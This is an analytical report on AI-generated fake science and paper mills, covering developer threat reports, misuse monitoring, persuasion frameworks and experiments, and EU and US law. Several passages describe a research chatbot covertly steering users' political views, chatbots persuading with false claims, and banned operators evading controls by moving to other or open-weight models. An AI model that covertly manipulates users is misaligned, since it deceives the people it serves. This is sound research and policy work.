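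The fake newsrooms published far more but had less success. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to supply about 70 websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. The sites exposed their connection on 11 September 2025, when they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. Anthropic describes the ban as early, but its report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network apparently kept its account for at least eleven weeks after that date in September.

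OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes another false research body. Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, and OpenAI rated the operation 5, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre's local staff apparently did their research in good faith, and that much of what the centre published was their own work. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior.

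### Why the reports contain no paper mills

None of the operations in these reports was a paper mill or a campaign built on fabricated medical or climate research, but a few were related to scientific disinformation. The Chinese operation in OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) produced posts accusing Vietnam of environmental harm in the South China Sea. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes posts that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices, most of which drew little or no response. An Iranian campaign in Anthropic's report attributed false claims to real research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

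Part of the explanation is what the companies look for. Anthropic defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate public debate. A paper mill has no such aim, and its customers may even prefer that nobody read the paper. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so common kinds of misuse could be missing.

A paper mill would also be hard to recognise. Its requests would look much like those of a legitimate language-editing company, which submits manuscripts by hundreds of unrelated authors from one account. Someone who needs a single false paper might make only a dozen requests in an afternoon. Investigators of influence operations can match a model's output to posts that appear soon afterwards, but a mill's paper comes out months later under a customer's name.

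Developers are also less likely to receive useful tips about paper mills. Meta has staff who look for fake accounts and pass on what they find. Publishers had acted on hardly any of the papers in which Topaz's team found invented references, so few are likely to be sending leads to AI companies. They could send evidence such as Topaz's cluster of eleven suspicious papers. The developer could then search its logs, if it still had them, for passages from those papers and see what else the same account had written. Such cooperation would probably catch more mills than a better classifier would.

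Paper mills might also expose themselves when they use a chatbot for routine office work. Some users in a romance-scam network that OpenAI traced to Cambodia revealed what they did, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. A mill that had a chatbot draft its price list for authorship would be just as easy to identify.

The Breakout Scale would be a poor guide to the importance of such a case. A fabricated trial read only by fifty oncologists would rate a 1 because it had reached one community, even if some of the oncologists changed how they treat patients.

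### The cost to researchers with unpublished work

Investigators can't tell a paper mill from an editing service without reading manuscripts. Suppose a million accounts use a model to edit scientific text and 100 of them belong to mills. A classifier that flags 90% of the mills and 0.1% of the other accounts would produce 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. At an hour per account, one person could check them all in about seven months, which is feasible for a large company. But more than nine in ten of the accounts checked would belong to honest users, whose drafts the investigator would have read.

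Those drafts may contain a hypothesis that a rival could test first, an invention the researcher has yet to patent, or details about patients. The person reading them would also work for a company that may sell research tools to the researcher's competitors.

Anthropic's investigations into biological weapons risks show how closely such investigations can examine scientific work. Its investigators examined a virologist's grant application and identified parts that Claude had drafted, including the hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistical plans. In another case, they assessed thousands of messages that a bird flu researcher had exchanged with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the scientists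 and their institutions, and did not claim that they meant any harm.

In two cases involving toxins, Anthropic could not reliably tell harmful intent from drug research, and it banned the accounts for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. That rule would not apply to a paper mill in a country where Claude is available. The developer would need a rule against fabricated research, a standard of proof, and a way for honest researchers to appeal.

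Bulk summaries reduce reading but can expose private information. *CLIOPATRA* describes extracting such information from the kind of summaries Clio produces, despite the precautions. Even if a summary contains no names, a research topic can identify a person when only two or three laboratories work on it.

Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their conversations. These agreements are valuable to a hospital with patient records, but they prevent anyone from checking past conversations for patterns of misuse. One of Anthropic's biology cases involved a service with such an agreement, and the company seems to have learned of the case mainly from a blocked request and from other accounts whose conversations it had kept. Anthropic concludes that providing advanced help with biology requires keeping some data and having some evidence of who the user is.

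That loss of privacy is probably worth accepting for dangerous pathogens. Routinely reading manuscripts to catch false papers is much harder to justify, since each false paper usually does less harm and there are so many honest users. A developer could keep logs long enough to cover peer review but let staff open them only after a specific complaint, such as one from a journal with evidence against a published paper.

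### What the companies choose to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which cases to report, and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. OpenAI's June 2026 report covered one campaign against data centres and another against OpenAI itself. The company found no sign that the data-centre campaign had spread beyond the campaign's own accounts, and it rated the other at 1, the bottom of the scale. It still gave the two campaigns a separate report and presented them as a matter of national technological leadership. Anthropic devoted a long section to Chinese competitors that copied Claude's abilities. The findings may well be accurate, but both companies had commercial reasons to publicise them, and no company has a comparable reason to disclose that its model wrote large numbers of fake cancer papers.

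The reports also leave out figures needed to judge how well monitoring works, such as how many accounts the companies flagged and how many they suspended by mistake. They cannot include operations the companies failed to detect. An increase in published cases from one year to the next may reflect more misuse or just more investigators. Anthropic admits some failures, including a Chinese surveillance operation that Claude assisted over many sessions without anyone intervening.

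Suspended users often come back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned a year after the company exposed it, now also using other companies' video tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of the operations the company disrupted appeared to use several models. The operator of a platform that supplied Claude to virologists regained access within days of Anthropic's ban. Identity checks at sign-up and warnings between companies, like the one OpenAI gave Anthropic, can slow their return.

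Neither measure affects someone who moves to an open-weight model. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help and described the use of Chinese models on local computers. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on a local model, so it kept running after Anthropic's ban stopped the design work. A paper mill could switch even more easily, because it needs only fluent scientific prose.

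## OpenAI's 2025 framework change: whether a developer must anticipate misuse

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI's rules required it to assess how persuasive its leading models were before releasing them. The company then dropped persuasion from those rules and left the problem to its usage policies and to investigators like those who exposed the Burke Institute. Critics think a developer should look for misuse before release, but it is less clear how much misuse by others a developer has to anticipate.

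### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests for the most serious dangers its models might pose. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) tracked four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. It rated each on a four-level scale. For persuasion, the scale compared a model's output with what people already produce, because any text a model can write costs almost nothing to produce.

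| Level | Persuasive effect comparable to | What OpenAI could do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable paper, or a talk with a randomly chosen person | Release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest | Neither |

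The rating that decided a release was the one after safeguards. OpenAI also planned to test versions without safeguards, including some fine-tuned for misuse.

A model's ability to write fake trial reports would hardly have affected its rating. A convincing journal article is typical human writing, so a model that could produce one would have been rated "medium", and OpenAI could have released it. The scale also ignored whether the text was true, so an honest op-ed and a fabricated one would have scored the same if they had the same effect on readers. The 2023 rules therefore committed OpenAI to measuring something related to scientific disinformation, but they probably would not have kept OpenAI from releasing a model because of it.

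### The April 2025 version

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria for tracking a danger. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research met the criteria, but persuasion did not. OpenAI did not specify which of the five persuasion failed, and also left it off a second list of dangers that it was still studying.

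Another reason the company gave was that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as standards for labelling AI-made content. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, lists what would replace the tests: the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

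Fabricated science fits the five criteria better than one might expect. The route to harm is plausible, and the Adelaide group has shown that part of it can be measured. Although fraud is old, cheap fake papers arguably count as net new, because OpenAI applies that term to outcomes that nobody could have achieved at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. A single false cancer trial is not severe in OpenAI's sense, though a vaccine scare could conceivably kill thousands over the years. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because the harm comes slowly and journals can retract papers. Retraction is a poor remedy in practice, however; *The Lancet* took twelve years to retract the 1998 paper on vaccines and autism.

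OpenAI had a defensible reason to leave scientific disinformation out of a framework for catastrophes, but whether it should test for such disinformation elsewhere is a separate question. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers many lesser harms, though the measures it listed to replace the persuasion category are mostly about politics.

The April 2025 version still seems to be in force. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* promised a revision, prompted by hacking risks rather than persuasion. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds to a new model.

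OpenAI again addresses persuasion in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy European and Californian rules. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, covering influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks before release, but for manipulation it describes its approach as exploratory, sets no levels, and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand.

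### Google and Anthropic

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was the latest on Google DeepMind's list as of July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls this threshold exploratory too, but it assesses a new frontier model against its thresholds before the first public release.

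Google and OpenAI seem to agree that manipulation does its damage slowly and that society can defend itself. Google concludes that very costly security for the model's weights would be excessive, but it still runs the tests. This seems a better inference than OpenAI's, because the slowness of a harm is a reason to spend less on preventing it but a weak reason not to measure it.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told a model to manipulate people's choices of investments or dietary supplements. The model had the least success on health, and success in one field did not predict success in another. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's test results on politics or money will predict much about its results on medicine.

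Even Google's threshold would not cover most scientific disinformation, because the threshold concerns people who talk to the model. A doctor who reads a fabricated trial in a journal may never have used Gemini.

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, was the latest on its page in early December. A fake cancer trial falls well short of a catastrophe, but Anthropic did test Claude Opus 4.6 for help with academic fraud and reported the result in the model's system card. So a company can test for a harm without calling it catastrophic, and it can also stop testing without explanation, as Anthropic seems to have done.

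### How persuasive the models are

Two experiments from 2026 bear on whether OpenAI gave up a useful test.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policy questions, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a nonpolitical topic, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the chatbots moved it by about 12.9. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

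The chatbots' advantage over the coached debaters seems to have come from volume. It disappeared when the researchers held the chatbots to the length and speed of human messages, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were very poor at noticing which persuaders were making things up. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't assign some chatbots to lie, but they are worrying for science because a fabricated paper can contain as many specific claims as a real one. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out falsehoods, the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend more on the people who build and deploy it.

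Five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for a patient choosing a cancer treatment, who may decide within a week.

The results also suggest that the 2023 scale would have become awkward to apply. In these conversations the chatbots, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, were far more persuasive than a randomly chosen person, the benchmark for "medium". It is unclear whether they matched a country-wide change agent, the benchmark for "high", but OpenAI would have had to decide, and a "high" rating would have blocked the release.

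In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot to use for their own purposes. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. A second group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

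| | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on that question could well be zero, though a more sensitive index of three questions showed a small effect that was just statistically significant. Four in ten people in the covert group never received the message because the subject hardly came up. That explains only part of the difference from the open conversation, since the estimated effect on those who did receive the message was still only about a fifth as large. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. People in the covert group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

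Velez and colleagues show that persuasive conversations can be rare in ordinary use, which gives OpenAI's decision some support. A laboratory test of persuasion measures what happens once such a conversation has begun. Unlike a test before release, monitoring can detect how often these conversations occur.

However, neither experiment measured belief in fabricated science. Both were mostly about policy questions, on which people can reasonably differ, and both studied people in conversation with a model. A fabricated trial, by contrast, can reach a doctor who is already searching for evidence on a drug. It can also enter a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, and change treatment advice even if no reader found it especially persuasive.

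A more relevant experiment would give doctors a mix of real trial reports and ones a model had invented, then ask how they would treat a described patient. It would need careful debriefing but would be much smaller than either of these studies.

### The case for a duty and the case against

One argument for a duty to anticipate misuse is that this misuse is so obvious that no developer can plausibly claim to be surprised by it today. Critics mentioned paper mills within days of Galactica's release, and Galactica's leader later conceded that the team should have known better than to rely on visitors' good faith.

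The developer is also in the best position to test a model for potential misuse, because it has the model months before anyone else and can examine it with and without safeguards. Testing can take little effort compared with training. One researcher ran the Adelaide group's 2025 test by hand in four days, while training a leading model costs many millions of dollars. If the developer intends to publish the weights, its last chance to act on the results is before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

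The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, also asks its members to evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly in its 2018 *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*. Under the code, a machine-learning system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict should be reassessed frequently in use or not deployed. The code binds individual members, not their employers.

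One objection is that the deceiver is to blame. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), argued that people ordinarily trace a harm back to a free and deliberate act and usually stop there. Inventing a cancer trial is such an act, so on this view the developer is no more responsible than the maker of the deceiver's word processor.

Sceptics can also point out that fraud flourished before language models existed, and that nobody can predict every use of a general tool. People misused GPT-3, for example, in ways OpenAI had not expected. Caution also harms some people, such as scientists who need help writing in English, and it can concentrate power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind the most persuasive systems could sway public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company could do the same by deciding which scientific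 claims its models may defend.

People in this debate often misunderstand each other because "anticipating misuse" can mean at least three things: thinking about misuse in advance, measuring how much a model would help with it, and stopping it. Suppose a laboratory is about to release a model for scientific writing that is much more capable than Galactica.

### The duty to foresee

The laboratory would have to write down, before release, who might misuse the model and how. That takes a few people a few days.

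The argument about blame fails because a developer can anticipate a fraud without accepting the blame for it. If anything, ignorance makes the developer's position worse. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), hold that people can be complicit in a wrong if they should have known they were contributing to it, even if they did not. A developer can't predict every misuse, so it has a duty to anticipate only those a careful developer would expect, which plainly include fabricated papers.

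The weakness of this duty is that people can meet it with a paragraph of platitudes. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to discuss the possible good and bad consequences of their work. Authors who thought the requirement did not apply to them could say so. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues studied the results in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. The conference replaced the mandatory statement with a checklist in 2021.

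### The duty to test

The laboratory could measure the risk of misuse by running a test like the Adelaide group's on the new model, with requests for invented trial reports instead of health myths. It could then ask people who know research fraud to produce a fake paper with and without the model, and compare how many hours each takes.

The long history of fraud is a reason to compare a new model with existing tools. If those tools already make fake papers easy to produce, the comparison will show that the new model adds little, and the laboratory can release it with less worry. Without the comparison, a laboratory that points to past fraud is only guessing how much its model adds.

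The objection that testing costs too much is stronger for small developers. A university group, or the two students who rebuilt GPT-2, could not afford nine studies with 10,000 people. But the duty to test can grow with the model's ability and reach, and almost any developer can afford a few hundred automated requests. Testing by itself withholds nothing from honest users, so the argument about lost benefits hardly applies.

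OpenAI's preference for monitoring is the most serious challenge. Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, whose danger depends on accounts and audiences that no test of a model can reveal. It makes much less sense for fabricated papers, since the published monitoring reports describe no paper mills, and it fails entirely for open-weight models, because the developer can't watch downloaded copies. OpenAI published two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, four months after it dropped persuasion from its framework.

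A test is of little use if no result could change what the developer does. OpenAI's 2023 framework at least tied a rating to a decision, whereas its staged release of GPT-2 never specified what evidence would stop the release. The laboratory should decide in advance what it would do if, for example, the model cut the time needed to produce a convincing fake from three weeks to a day. It might add safeguards, keep the model on its own servers, or warn journals.

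### The duty to prevent

A strict duty to prevent misuse would forbid a developer to release the model unless nobody could write a false paper with it. That goes too far, because an honest doctor and a fraudster can send the same table with the same request, and the developer could stop the fraudster only by refusing the doctor too. The developer would also be withholding large benefits, and the fraudster could use another model.

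Frida Kuhlau and colleagues reached a similar view about dual-use research in biology, meaning research that can serve both good and harmful ends. In *Taking Due Care* (2008), they thought preventing bioterrorism was beyond life scientists' responsibility, but they accepted duties to consider the harmful implications of one's work, protect access to dangerous material and report suspicious activity. The comparison is imperfect because a pathogen can kill far more people than a false paper, and because access to general scientific prose is much harder to restrict than access to a virus. Both differences suggest that a developer has a weaker duty to prevent misuse here than a virologist does.

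Someone who uses a model to deceive is responsible for the deception, but the developer is still responsible for taking some precautions. A decorator who leaves a client's front door unlocked is partly to blame for a burglary, because locking it takes almost no effort and keeps out nobody who should be there. The developer of a hosted model can take similar precautions, such as adding the reminder about research ethics that raised refusals in the Colorado tests, or keeping logs long enough to answer a journal's complaint. Refusing every request to write up a clinical trial would go too far, because it would also block legitimate researchers.

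Developers can prevent misuse of published weights mainly by deciding whether to publish them. If tests show that a model helps a fraudster far more than anything already available, the laboratory has good reason to offer it as a hosted service before releasing the weights. If an equally capable model is already free to download, holding back achieves little. Under its framework, Google considers what other public models can do, and OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The risk is that every developer could use the others' releases to justify its own. OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its requirements are meant to limit this risk. It must rigorously confirm the rival's release, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do not apply to fabricated science, because OpenAI's framework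 sets no requirements for it.

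## The EU AI Act: what the law requires before release

OpenAI could drop persuasion from its framework because it wrote the framework itself. A developer that offers a model in the European Union also has to follow the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Act contains no rule against generating false science. Its closest provisions cover where a text came from and the dangers of the largest models.

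### Marking and labelling machine-written text

Article 50 sets separate duties for providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. The European Commission's *Article 50* reproduces the text now in force, which requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Watermarks like those in Gemini's and Claude's text are one way to comply.

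Providers must have this ready when they launch the system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that a mark does not satisfy the law without a means of detecting it. The guidelines list independent researchers and the media among those who should benefit, but not scientific journals. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

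A provider need not mark text if its system only does standard editing or leaves the user's meaning largely unchanged. Someone who invents a trial, writes it up and has a chatbot correct the grammar may therefore lawfully get unmarked text. The guidelines also exclude short sequences of numbers and source code, including code in markup languages. If a developer argued that this covers LaTeX, the format in which the AI Scientist writes its papers, a court would probably disagree, because people read the finished paper.

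Deployers have to visibly label text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission, these matters include public health and scientific developments that may be publicly debated. One of its examples is a lifestyle website's article comparing the effects of diets on a disease, which is similar to the false health posts in the Adelaide tests. A supplement company that publishes an AI-written article about its herbal extract would normally have to label it.

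The label is unnecessary if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives academic peer review as an example of human review. The reviewer must be a person who examines the substance, including the facts, so a spell-check or a review by another AI is not enough. A fabricated trial that passes peer review would need no label. Reviewers usually take the authors' data on trust, so even a careful reviewer could miss that the patients never existed.

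The labelling duty does not cover some deceivers, such as a private person who posts an AI-written vaccine scare on social media. The guidelines also exempt a company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the use of AI to its agency. By the same reasoning, a doctor who buys a paper from a mill would probably not be a deployer. The mill would be a deployer, but it already lies about who wrote its papers, so it is unlikely to label them honestly.

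A label would also have made little difference to the 2025 climate paper credited to Grok 3, whose promoters advertised its AI author.

### Dates and the marking code

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers with systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Deployers do not have to label text generated before August.

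The European Commission announced the final version of a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July (Paul, Weiss, *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*), including Google (Mishcon de Reya, *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, 2026).

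The Commission has judged the code adequate, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. Other companies must do so another way and may receive more requests for information. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code concerns only marks and labels, so a company could follow it fully while its chatbot wrote fake trials on request.

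### Models with systemic risk

The Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists what these providers must do: document the model's training and testing, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

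The Act presumes that a model may pose such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a provider can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable or influential. Leading models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fall under these rules.

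Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Article 55 is the closest the Act comes to the duty to test discussed in the previous section.

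It is debatable whether false science counts as a systemic risk. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health that can spread at scale. Thousands of fake trials entering treatment guidelines would seem to qualify. But the risk must also be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can already write a plausible paper. A provider could reasonably conclude that its new model adds too little to the risk for it to count as systemic.

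The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives providers more detail than the Act. Its signatories assess a model's systemic risks before they put it on the market, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and send the Commission a report. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

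The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A campaign of false vaccine studies could fit this description, but a postdoctoral researcher who invents measurements to win promotion would not, because that person wants a publication and may not care whether anyone believes it. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health. A company could therefore test for fabricated medical research under the code, but the code does not require such tests.

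### Where foreseeable misuse matters in law

The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions*). Writing a fake paper with a scientific text generator plainly fits this definition, but the definition has an effect only where another article uses the term.

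The EU AI Act's main requirements before release apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Providers of these systems must estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse and reduce them. General scientific writing is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

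The same amendment introduced a much stricter rule for sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not offer a system that foreseeably generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, restricting use and detecting abuse, and it expects the provider to correct reported misuse.

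A developer could use nearly all of these measures against false papers, but the law does not require it to. Treating prohibited images differently from false papers makes some sense, because a classifier can often recognise a prohibited image from the image alone, whereas a fabricated results table may look exactly like a real one. But this does not explain why the law requires no safeguards even when users openly say that their data are invented.

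### Who enforces the rules

According to Massa, Grech and Scicluna of the law firm WH Partners, the Act's enforcement provisions for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, but downloaded copies would remain in use.

The Commission's AI Office also supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, order access to a system and require a company to keep data as evidence. National authorities supervise most other systems.

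The maximum fine for breaking the rules on transparency or general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the Act's prohibitions, including the one on intimate images, the maximum rises to €35 million or 7%. Developers do not face these fines merely because somebody used their model to write a false paper.

### Galactica in December 2026

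If Meta had waited until December 2026 to release Galactica, unchanged, the Act's exemption for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research would hardly have covered it. Galactica was on a public website where anyone could request an encyclopedia entry on eating crushed glass. Offering it for free would not have helped either, because the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can place a model on the market without charging for it.

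The next issue is size. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens processed and by six. Galactica's largest version has 120 billion parameters and processed about 450 billion tokens, since the team went through its corpus more than four times:

6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (4.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³.

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold for systemic risk, but it exceeds 10²³, the level above which the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a text-generating model as general-purpose unless its abilities are narrow. The 30-billion-parameter version, at about 8 × 10²², falls just below that level.

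Galactica's licence banned commercial use, which might have deterred a paper mill but would have disqualified the model from the AI Act's open-source exemption. The exemption requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines do not accept a ban on commercial use. Without the exemption, Meta would have had to write more documentation.

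| Duty | Would it bind Meta? | Effect on a fabricated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with an AI | Yes, for the demo, unless this is obvious | None |
| Mark the text and provide a detector | Yes for the demo, no for the weights alone | May show that a machine wrote the report |
| Document the model and its tests | Probably, for the largest version | None, since Meta chooses most of the tests |
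| Adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Probably, for the largest version | None |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | No, unless the Commission designated the model | None |
| Guard against foreseeable misuse | No | None |

The second row depends on the guidelines' distinction between a system and a model. An open-source system that generates text must mark its output, but a model on its own is only a component, and the European Commission encourages its developer to build in a mark without requiring it. Anyone who used the weights to run a public website would become a provider and have to mark the text. A paper mill in the EU that built its own writing tool on Galactica would arguably also become a provider and have to watermark its fake papers.

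Meta could therefore have complied with the Act by adding a watermark and a detector to the demo and preparing documentation. Its published tests on stereotypes and toxicity could have gone into that documentation unchanged. The Act would not have required Meta to find out how readily Galactica wrote false medical articles.

### Product liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

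The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. False science more often causes losses that the directive doesn't cover, such as when a journal wastes its reviewers' time, a research group spends a grant following up an invented result, or an honest scientist loses a job to someone who bought their papers.

A patient who gave up chemotherapy for the herbal extract would have suffered damage that the directive covers, but would still have to link it to a defect in the model. A recital to the directive states that information is not a product. The Court of Justice took a similar view under the old rules in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.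 The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its developer designs how it responds to each user. A patient might therefore argue that the missing safeguards were the defect. That argument has some force when the chatbot gave the patient false advice, but is much weaker when a fraudster used the model to write a paper that the patient's doctor read in a journal.

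### The United States

No federal law imposes a general duty on American developers to test text generators for misuse before release. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping control. New York has a similar law. Fake papers do harm gradually and through many separate decisions, so they fall outside such definitions. Another California law, the *AI Transparency Act* (2024), requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text.

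In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr, a text-generation service, of giving its customers the means to produce fake product reviews, and Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering that feature. The commission set the order aside in December 2025, after a change of administration. Its original reasoning could have applied to a service that specialised in fake clinical trials, though probably not to a general chatbot.

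Where no specific statute applies, an injured person can sue for negligence. They have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. The developer can be liable even if someone else carried out the deception, because courts sometimes hold a defendant responsible for failing to guard against another person's foreseeable wrongdoing. Causation is probably harder to prove. An injured patient, for example, would have to trace the injury from a treatment decision to a paper and then to one company's model, and show that the fraudster would not have used another model if that one had refused.

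American product liability law, like European law, is difficult to apply to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Courts may treat chatbots differently. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against Character.AI proceed where they concerned the design of its app, and declined at that stage to hold that its chatbot's output was protected speech.

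The First Amendment would also limit a law aimed directly at false science. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat falsehood alone as grounds for punishment. Governments can still punish fraud, such as using an invented trial to sell a supplement. A law that made developers block false scientific claims in general would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

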